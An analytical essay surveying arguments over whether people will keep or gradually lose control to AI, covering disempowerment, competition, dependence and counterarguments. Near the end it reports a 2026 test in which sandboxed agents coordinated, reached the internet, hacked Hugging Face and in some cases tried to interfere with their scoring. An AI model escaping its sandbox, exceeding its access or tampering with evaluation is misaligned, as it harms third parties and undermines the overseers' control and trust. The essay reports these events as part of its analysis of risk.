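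It is also unclear whether developers could create the instinct. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are closely linked to chemistry and physiology. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried a much simpler setup, in which a "mother" network trains a "child" network in a tiny simulated world. People in this world ask for water, which may be poisoned, while the child can earn rewards by doing its own task. Balogh proves that if neither the child's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to these people, it will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harming them. Care therefore has to come from outside the child's objective.

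Balogh's mechanism combines a fixed definition of harm, a learned measure of which actions are acceptable, and a veto on the others. In an experiment that added speech to the water world, networks with these protections did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the veto applies regardless of the network's preferences, so the network is not much like a mother who wants to keep her instincts. Hinton's proposal depends on the child choosing to keep the mechanism, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would.

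### The sparrows' owl and the ants' humans

The closest thing to a species inviting in a more powerful one is a fable. Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a flock of sparrows tired from days of nest-building. One suggests that an owl could make life easier by looking after the old and the young, giving advice and watching for the neighbourhood cat. The flock is delighted and decides to look for an owl egg or an abandoned chick. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The elder, Pastus, replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and soon discover how hard this is without one to practise on. Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

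Unlike the wolves, these sparrows make a choice. They have a reason for it, they hear an objection, and no rival flock is pressuring them. But they don't have a good idea of what they are choosing, and they put off finding out until it may be too late to refuse. Scronkfinkle is in a worse position because he understands the danger and has not agreed to it, but a grown owl could eat him as easily as the others.

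The fable assumes the danger, because everyone knows that owls eat small birds. But much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it would want anything harmful. The fable is more useful as an illustration of how a group might talk itself into handing over control than as evidence of what would happen next.

The sparrows know what they want from an owl, but in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether a much weaker party could even give sensible instructions. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants would understand it, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans.

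In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In the second, humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to the ants and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. The ants could not have predicted this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

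Conitzer then tries tighter rules. Under one, humans may only give information, but they cannot explain infection to an ant. Under another, they may only do things that ants would recognise, so they can steer a sick ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal. So he loosens the rules again. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

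Instructions that ants can understand rule out most of the help humans could give, while broader instructions leave humans to decide what ants want. Consent is also a problem, because an ant could not understand even a description of the risks, as a surgeon's patient can.

People may not be in the ants' position, since they have language and an AI could use it to explain a great deal. Conitzer considers that AI may end up only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He does not see how anyone could be confident of this, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also grants that the analogy fails in other ways, since ants could never have created such an arrangement, while we are the ones creating AI.

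### Species that get along

Most relations between real species are much less dramatic than those in fables about owls and anteaters, which are chosen to worry people. Some are mutualistic, meaning both sides gain. Bees pollinate crops, so people have good reason to keep them alive. In other cases, one species avoids conflict with another. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish goes somewhere else because that is easier than getting rid of jellyfish. Most often the stronger species is indifferent, as people are to nearly all plankton. Perhaps AI would treat people in one of these ways even if its goals differed from theirs. Greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them.

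This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a more capable species must destroy a weaker one. But the number of peaceful relations is little evidence that any particular one will be peaceful. People ignore most plankton because they have no use for them or for the water they live in. They were just as indifferent to many rainforest species, but destroyed them by clearing the land. People occupy land and use electricity that an AI might want, so their position is more like that of the rainforest species.

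A species can also benefit from mutualism without controlling the relationship. Beekeepers replace queens and truck hives to distant orchards, and the bees have no say in either decision. The bees' protection depends on people continuing to need them, which could change if someone found a cheaper way to pollinate almonds.

Wolves and geladas, which are large grazing monkeys, have a more equal arrangement in the Ethiopian highlands. The wolves catch rodents among the geladas and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, although the young would be easy prey. One hypothesis is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make rodents easier to catch. When researchers saw a wolf seize a young gelada, the adults drove the wolf off and would not let it come back. The geladas are strong enough to end the arrangement whenever it stops suiting them.

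### Choice, foresight, benefit and withdrawal

The cases differ most clearly when one asks the same four questions of the weaker party in each.

| Weaker party | Did it choose? | Could it foresee the result? | Did it benefit? | Could it withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves that became dogs | Some may have chosen to scavenge; none chose domestication | No | Yes in food and numbers; some breeds have poor health | At first; many dogs now could not |
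| Babies | No | No | Usually | Only by growing up |
| Bostrom's sparrows | Most did | A few saw the danger | Bostrom doesn't say | Probably not once the owl had grown |
| Conitzer's ants | Conitzer sets this aside | No | Partly in most memoirs; harmed in the second | Conitzer doesn't say |
| Geladas living among wolves | Yes, by tolerating them | Probably well enough | Probably | Yes |

Only the geladas do reasonably well on all four, and they have given up hardly any control. Dogs and babies benefit from their position but did not choose it, so a good outcome under a stronger party's control is not evidence that the weaker party agreed to that control.

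People deciding about AI could choose, as the sparrows do, and they could notice what is happening more easily than the wolves could. Domestication took so many generations that no wolf saw both the beginning and the end. If people handed over control within a few decades, many would remember how things worked before, and some would still know how to do the work themselves.

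## The view that people will hand over control step by step

Those who expect a gradual handover think that each step would make sense to whoever took it, and that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors. By the time people disliked the result, they would be unable to manage without AI. On this view, people might lose control even if they noticed it happening and sincerely wanted to stay in charge.

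### Drifting into dependence

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a writer who argued, before today's AI existed, that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power knowingly or machines to seize it. At first, people would let machines decide because the results were better. Later, the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

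The passage comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, an American mathematician whose home-made bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Many technologists learned of it when the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in an essay in *Wired*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the extract, when Joy's main concern was technology that destructively copies itself. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the argument is right, and people who share nothing else with him now make much the same argument.

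Kaczynski denied that people would give up power voluntarily, but in his account they choose every early step without choosing the position they end up in. Altman's president, who follows an AI's recommendations one at a time, would reach that position in the same way.

### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the reasoning in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

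1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give AI most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

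"Better" can mean cheaper or faster as well as wiser. A bank might give its lending decisions to an AI that judges borrowers no better than its loan officers do, because the AI costs a hundredth as much. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo staff co-wrote the study, but if its figures are even roughly right, people who insist on driving themselves put others on the road at greater risk than a driverless car would.

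The claim about manipulation describes AI taking control, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it. But manipulation would affect how well people could choose what to hand over. AI Impacts quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, but he cannot tell from interviews or trial periods which of them have his interests at heart and which only interview well.

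AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and it does not seem to disempower them. An airline's scheduling program makes thousands of decisions better than any employee could, yet the airline is still in charge of it. AI Impacts quotes a 2014 remark by the researcher Paul Christiano that suggests why this might not last. He described a world in which machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. The airline controls its program because people decide where to fly, notice when the schedules go wrong and can buy a different program. If AI did all of that too, the airline's directors would have far fewer ways to control it.

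Making most decisions does not necessarily mean having control. A chief executive makes far fewer than 1% of her company's decisions and can still direct it. People could likewise leave nearly all decisions to AI and keep the few that direct the rest, so the argument needs a reason why people would lose those few as well. Whether the resulting future would be bad is a separate question, and people who favour a deliberate handover answer it differently.

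### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer such a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems depend on human labour and thought, which ties them to human needs even when nobody is steering them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because no one has ever seen a society without it.

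Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left other work for people. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, firms would stop paying most people to do it, and people without pay could not influence what firms produce through what they buy. Strikes would lose their force, and a company so harmful that few people would agree to work there could use AI instead.

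Firms would have reasons to replace people with AI even without pressure from competitors. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a new accountant takes years to train. Employers also have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for human staff, but not for an AI. Expectations matter too, because if students believe that AI will soon read medical scans, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI.

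Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who took rising pay as proof that AI was not replacing people would discover their mistake late. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants rather than with AI alone. Those teams could win because they are more efficient, even if the values in their work had drifted from those of people working alone.

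States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Even a dictator needs police, who sometimes refuse to shoot protesters. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with AI would have less reason to bargain with its citizens and would be much better at predicting protests.

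The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil has paid for free healthcare and many government jobs, but citizens have little say in how the country is run. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their comforts. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, wrongly lists both countries with Venezuela among those where most citizens live in abject poverty, largely because the state has no incentive to look after them. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions may survive if people build them early enough. However, Norway still needs its citizens' labour and taxes them heavily, so it doesn't show whether such institutions would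 survive once the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to this view, because rich countries spend a great deal on them although most no longer work. But pensioners vote, and they live alongside workers who expect to grow old. Nobody knows how governments would treat a population in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, choose and pass on ideas among themselves, that limit on harmful ideas would disappear. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other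 companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. AI companies now adjust their products to keep it from appearing, so people could still deal with this case.

Losses in one domain could spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing people can use the money to lobby against rules that would stop it and to persuade the public that such rules are unnecessary. The tobacco industry did both for decades. Even a remedy for losses in one domain can make things worse in another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would replace the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on its payments. This would give the state more power over them at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

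Losing control might be quite pleasant if it takes the form Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

### Dependence and lost skills

Relying on AI also creates a need for more of it, which is a further reason to expect people to lose control of the important decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems that start by writing emails, then supervise departments, and eventually run supply chains too large for any person to manage. As more businesses work at the speed of AI, a manager who wants to read everything before signing it holds up the chain. The obvious remedy is to give her job to an AI too, which speeds up the chain further.

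Eventually, people could no longer remove AI from essential services without risking collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which a country could not shut off without immense harm. Armies would be in a similar position, because an army that gave up its AI would be no match for one that kept it. People would not dare to turn the AI off, even if the off switch worked perfectly and the AI did nothing to stop them.

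Krook argues that people would lose control even to an AI that acted in their best interests. As AI improved, people who made their own decisions would do worse as a result, so people would make fewer decisions and lose the ability to make them. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable of managing them. The singer Britney Spears was in one from 2008 to 2021, while she still toured the world and choreographed dances.

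The comparison with Spears conveys well how it might feel to live under somebody else's good judgement. It is less good at explaining how people would come to live that way, because a judge imposed the arrangement on Spears and she fought to end it. She also had advantages that humanity might lack. She could still do her job, fans campaigned for her, and a court with power over her guardian was able to end the arrangement, and did. Krook also assumes, without argument, that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and someone who would happily let an AI manage their pension has no reason to accept that.

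His evidence on AI and lost skills is largely self-reported. In one survey he cites, 319 office workers and other professionals described 936 uses of generative AI at work. They reported putting in less mental effort, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it. The clinicians who became slightly worse at finding tumours unaided are better evidence, though only about one skill.

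Skills can also disappear without anyone forgetting them. Krook describes a study of over 160 countries which found that technology had greatly reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing since the 1950s, and with them the places where workers could learn the craft. Older workers may have kept their skills until they retired. If AI did the work of junior lawyers, there could still be excellent senior lawyers for another 30 years, but hardly any after that.

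More reliable AI might make this worse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which people can restrain AI only if they keep some abilities that do not depend on it. Maintaining those abilities takes effort, which is worthwhile only because AI sometimes fails. Suppose each generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of a failure that leaves people to cope alone. The chance of at least one failure within a human generation is then about 10% if 10 generations of AI pass in that time (1 − 0.99^10), and about 63% if 100 do. When failures are rare enough, people who let their skills lapse do better than people who keep them up, so the skills decline until too few people have them to keep AI in check. This is only a model, but people do neglect other backups they rarely need, such as paper maps in cars.

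### Two firms and their owners

Competition could bring about a handover even if some owners badly wanted to stay in charge. In a hypothetical example, two firms share a market, and each can either keep humans in charge of its decisions or hand them to AI. If both keep humans in charge, each firm earns 10. If only one hands over, it undercuts its rival and earns 14, while the rival earns 4. If both hand over, neither has an advantage, and after a price war each earns 8.

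| What one firm earns | Rival keeps human decision-makers | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps human decision-makers | 10 | 4 |
| It hands over | 14 | 8 |

A firm earns 4 more by handing over control, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival refuses, and 8 instead of 4 if the rival also hands over control. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both firms therefore hand over control and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the case of the 100 banks.

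Suppose an owner values control for its own sake and would give up 5 in earnings to keep it. Keeping control is then worth 15 to her instead of 10 if her rival also keeps it, and 9 instead of 4 if the rival hands it over. She would get less from handing over, which is worth 14 in the first case and 8 in the second. Handing over stops being dominant once an owner values control at more than 4. This value is her control premium, and experiments have tried to measure its size.

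If both owners value control at more than 4, both keep it. If one values it at 5 and the other at 1, the second hands over control and earns 14. The first keeps control and does not regret it, but she earns only 4, because the value she places on control is not income. If her firm needs 6 a year to repay its loans and replace worn-out equipment, it will close. The owners of all the surviving firms will then have handed over control, although half of the original owners preferred to keep it. An economist who studied only the survivors would conclude that owners care little about control.

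Even good evidence that people want control would not show that they will keep it. Whether they can keep it depends on how far they fall behind those who hand it over, and how long they can tolerate being behind. A family firm without debts might last for decades on low profits, while a company with impatient shareholders might replace its chief executive within a year.

The outcome also depends on the payoffs. If AI made the whole industry more productive, so that both firms earned 12 once both had handed over control, a firm whose rival had already done so would gain 8 by following. An owner who valued control at 6 would then keep it until her rival gave it up, and then give it up too.

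Competition could replace people suddenly rather than step by step. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the outcome depends on whether mixing people and machines in the same firm is profitable. If it is, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. If it isn't, every firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can drive the human firms out of business once machines become cheaper. The managers of those firms would not have delegated anything, so tracking how much they delegated would not have predicted the change.

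### Changing the payoffs

Governments can change the payoffs by fining firms that hand over control. With a fine of 5, a firm that handed over alone would earn 9 instead of 14, and two firms that both did so would earn 3 each instead of 8. Each firm would then do better by keeping control, whatever its rival did, so both would earn 10 and neither would pay the fine. Even an owner who cared nothing about control should support the fine, because without it she would earn 8. But if a joint handover earned each firm 12 without the fine, only owners who valued control at more than 2 would want it.

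A fine works only if it applies to everyone in the market. A foreign firm might not pay it, and a government that expected AI to strengthen its economy or army would hesitate to restrain its own firms. Companies would also lobby against it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to have more money to do so as the handover proceeds. *Position* therefore urges states to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to act for their citizens.

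Rival states might still agree to keep people in charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI, which is faster and potentially cheaper. But it suggests that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. This could appeal to governments that fear an accidental war more than they value a faster army. Unlike a limit on the number of missiles, it would be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily tell whether the officer who approves a launch is using her own judgement.

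Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and change their minds. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. People may also respond to what they expect of AI before it arrives, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail.

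Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". But they explain how resistance might fail without showing that it would be weak. Its strength probably depends a lot on when it comes. Workers who strike while their employers still need them have a great deal of leverage. If they wait until AI can do their jobs, they will have little leverage beyond their votes.

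### Owning the machines

People could also lose their jobs but keep their property. Most shareholders do not work for the companies they own, and if AI made those companies much richer, the shareholders could live well and keep choosing the directors. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which a person would own and AI agents would act through. One of its replies to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment is that the returns from automating human labour will have to flow somewhere. An owner would at least have a legal claim to them.

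Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy in this way, but doubt that they would stay influential. Suppose people start out earning all the income in the economy, and then their total income triples while the economy grows to 100 times its size. They would be three times as rich but would earn only 3% of all income, so businesses would mostly be serving someone or something else. If those other customers also wanted land and electricity, people might not even live comfortably on three times their old income.

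Ownership would not protect everyone, because many people own little beyond their ability to work. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so owners would be relying on the state to keep protecting their rights. Owners might also give up some of their claims willingly. *How to Count AIs* suggests that the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally let its AIs use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Each such deal could benefit the owner but would leave slightly fewer assets under human direction.

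### When delegation becomes permanent

Even if people handed over a great deal of control, they might be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the ways AI could lead to a permanent catastrophe and what would have to fail in each. On the gradual path, people transfer important authority to AI and their practical influence declines. The loss becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence. Evidence that people are delegating more, or have gone a long time without recovering, does not show that those means are gone.

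The case for expecting a permanent loss of control has a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "irreversible entanglement", but they describe AI becoming harder to switch off, and people sometimes do enormously difficult things, such as rebuilding much of Europe after 1945. Sienicki and Sienicki list several things that would make switching off easier, including fallback systems that do not depend on the AI, people who still have the relevant expertise, and tested transition procedures. A hospital that practised working without its AI twice a year could manage a day with it switched off. Without practice, its managers might have every legal right to switch it off but no acceptable way to treat patients in the meantime.

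Institutions can also learn. Sienicki and Sienicki see the safety record of industries such as aviation and nuclear energy as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if what they are trying to control improves faster.

How safe people would be depends largely on whether their ways of recovering could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are three, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing when people need it. If the failures are independent, all three will fail only 1 time in 1,000. If all three rely on the same AI, they may fail together, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying such probabilities for this reason. Kulveit and colleagues claim that losses spread between domains, which implies that the failures would not be independent. Courts, elections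 and skilled workers would be much closer to one safeguard than three if judges, voters and trainees all took their advice from the same few systems.

People could find out how close they are to losing control by occasionally taking back some of the decisions they have handed to AI, while that is still easy, and seeing whether they can still make them.

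## The view that people will keep control

Some people doubt that humans would ever hand over so much control that they would need to take it back. They point to people's distrust of machines, engineers' caution, AI's lack of a drive to dominate, and the long record of people staying in charge of software and companies that outperform them. These arguments are independent of one another, and they don't all concern the same kind of control.

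### Wanting a person in charge

In his October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Altman again imagined an AI running OpenAI. He said this might take a long time because people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if they shouldn't, even if that's irrational". As an example, he said that people want a human doctor even though an AI doctor may be better.

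If he is right, better performance won't be enough to make people hand over control. The preference need not be a mistake. Altman told Cowen that AI will eventually write a perfect poem and that Cowen won't care, because people care a lot about who made a work of art. He added that great chess players are obsessed with beating the person across the board and aren't bothered that a computer plays better. People who felt the same way about judges or prime ministers would not change their minds on learning that an AI judge makes fewer errors.

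But Altman was predicting only a delay. He thinks society may take much longer to get comfortable with AI decision-makers than AI takes to become good at making decisions. He also sells AI, so he has an interest in people getting comfortable with it. Later in the interview, Cowen asked whether Americans have enough trust to treat AI companies the way they treat doctors, lawyers and therapists. "By revealed preference, yes," Altman replied, meaning that people's behaviour already shows it. He also said that users consistently called ChatGPT their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when it made more errors than it does now. People may distrust AI in general and still rely on the one they talk to every day. Experiments on what people will give up to decide for themselves are better evidence than Altman's remarks.

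A human figurehead may also satisfy people who distrust machines. When Cowen objected that chief executives have an important public role, Altman suggested that he himself could keep that role while the AI worked out what to do. Shareholders who insisted on a human chief executive would still have one. Similarly, professional chess players still choose every move in a tournament, but they prepare with computers and usually accept the computer's evaluation of which moves are good.

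Those who want a human in charge are mostly individuals, such as patients, clients and voters. Their preference does more to keep humans formally in charge than to keep them making the actual decisions. They can also act on it only while someone offers a human alternative, and competition might prevent anyone from doing so.

### Would competent builders be so careless?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people able to build an extremely powerful AI would know better than to trust it blindly. He criticizes stories in which an AI carries out a goal too literally, such as one where an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town.

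Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they need both people and AI to be brilliant and stupid at once. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The AI would have to be able to rewire brains, yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers could hardly forget to include them.

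His evidence that people would be careful is the safety record of rich countries. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed rules and designs. He thinks people who predict disaster ignore this history. Similarly, he says, rich countries have long been able to put government cameras in every bar and bedroom, but their citizens would not accept it. On his account, norms and institutions determine how people use a technology. This argument concerns whole societies and effective control, since the tests are meant to ensure that AI does what people want.

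People could test AI thoroughly and still hand over control. Those who expect a gradual handover assume that the systems will mostly do well. A hospital that had tested a diagnostic AI for five years and found it better than its doctors would have more reason to rely on it than one that had never tested it. The testing Pinker describes therefore makes a reckless handover less likely, but it makes a careful one more likely because it gives people a reason to hand control to systems that pass.

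Pinker also says that an AI could not gain power over the physical world "unless its human victims worked to give it control" of much of it. It sounds absurd that people would do this if they saw themselves as victims, but they might see themselves as customers. Millions of people bought smart speakers and put them in their bedrooms, where governments had not put microphones. Companies control those speakers rather than the police, which is an important difference, but nobody had to overcome the public resistance that Pinker relies on.

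Safety culture also depends on noticing accidents and surviving them. Engineers made cars safer after many people had died in them. If a society slowly lost the ability to run its own affairs, there might be no accident to investigate, and the loss could be permanent by the time anyone measured it.

Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* describes OpenAI's July 2026 tests of many AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human help. OpenAI put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and expected it to work alone. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some also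 tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them.

The agents were not taking over the lab, and the incident partly supports Pinker because OpenAI was testing them. But the test itself gave the agents enough access to harm another company. Anthropic, a rival company, later paused some of its AI training, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since called for slower development, the Indian Express reports. Builders can evidently become more cautious, but none of these three had alone brought about the slowdown they are asking for.

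### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker also argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador devoted a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, to this point. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal get what it wants without determining what that is. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI did not evolve that way and never needed such an instinct. LeCun and Zador suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors.

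If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not associate intelligence with seeking dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. Females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Elephants are decent evidence for this, since males and females are presumably about equally intelligent but behave very differently.

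However, these examples show rank within a species, not one species' effect on another. A herd of female elephants with no hierarchy will still trample a farmer's maize because they want to eat it. Similarly, an AI could get in people's way while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that people are domesticating AI, which is another reason to expect it to be docile. On this account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI models to develop and release. When a chatbot behaves dangerously, its maker rushes to fix it, much as breeders select against dogs that bite. The article also reports the researcher Dan Hendrycks's opposing view that competition among companies and armies works like natural selection and will make AI selfish.

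Which of them is right depends on what the people who do the selecting want. Customers may reward a polite assistant, while an army may reward whatever wins battles. Breeders have produced aggressive dogs when they wanted them. By the article's test, AI would also start to go feral if AI systems designed their successors and chose which ones to release.

Some commentators on the 2026 incidents agree with LeCun and Zador about motives. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, a scholar of technology law objects to calling the agents "rogue". He argues that software with a fixed objective will try every available option, so companies that fail to specify its limits should not be surprised. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without any autonomy. OpenAI's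 agents broke into another company's systems with no apparent wish to rule anyone, so an AI may not need a drive to dominate to take access that people meant to withhold.

Even if LeCun and Zador are completely right that no AI will ever press for control that people withhold, people could still hand over control voluntarily. For example, the trustees of a pension fund might ask an AI for investment advice, find it better than their own judgement, and after five years let it trade without asking them. After ten years, perhaps none of them could explain what the fund owns or why. The AI would have no preference about who decides, would never have asked for more authority, and would stop trading as soon as they told it to. But nobody else could manage the portfolio without heavy losses, so the trustees would no longer have effective control.

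The trustees would probably have been warier of an ambitious AI. If everyone believed that AI has no ambitions, people would lose one of their main reasons for refusing to hand over control. A trust handover would be safer in such a world, and decision handovers might well be more common. LeCun and Zador's argument concerns effective control over whole societies but covers only what AI would do. They end by writing that even in a world war fought by robots, the robots would stay under human command and "we will have only ourselves to blame". People could likewise have only themselves to blame for a handover.

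### Software, companies and supervisors

People already live alongside things more capable than themselves. AI Impacts points out that software makes many decisions better than its owners could, yet doesn't disempower them. Grace and Young similarly point out that people generally avoid being overpowered by companies, even though a company is more competent than any individual. They suggest that people could likewise make AI systems compete for users and keep track of which ones are trustworthy. If so, both individuals and society as a whole would keep effective control over the systems they use.

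Companies may be easier to control than AI in some ways. They consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and courts can usually find their directors. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that to shut down a rogue AI agent, someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force a shutdown. He doubts that agents will generally stay under collective control, partly because competition encourages companies to develop them too fast. People have not always kept control of companies either. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until 1858, when the British government took over without giving Indians control.

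Competition among AI systems would help only if people could judge them. A commuter can compare two navigation apps by driving to work with each, but a government cannot try out two 30-year pension plans before choosing one. Grace and Young themselves illustrate the danger with Henry VI, who became king of England in 1422 at nine months old. He had formal control of the kingdom but was far less competent than his advisers. Two of his relatives fought bitterly over who should run the government, but their rivalry did not put Henry in charge.

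*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for expecting people to keep control. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people can keep very capable AI from gaining too much power.

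They expect people to have time to do this, because organisations adopt technology slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

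Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to monitoring machines. They do not want a person to approve every decision, which they concede would either turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. Instead, people could audit a system before using it, have it flag anything unusual, and give it only the access it needs. Circuit breakers could stop it automatically, and designers could make its actions reversible. Companies would be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, so the risks would be "a natural check against ceding too much control". This is a claim about effective control, both in individual companies and across society.

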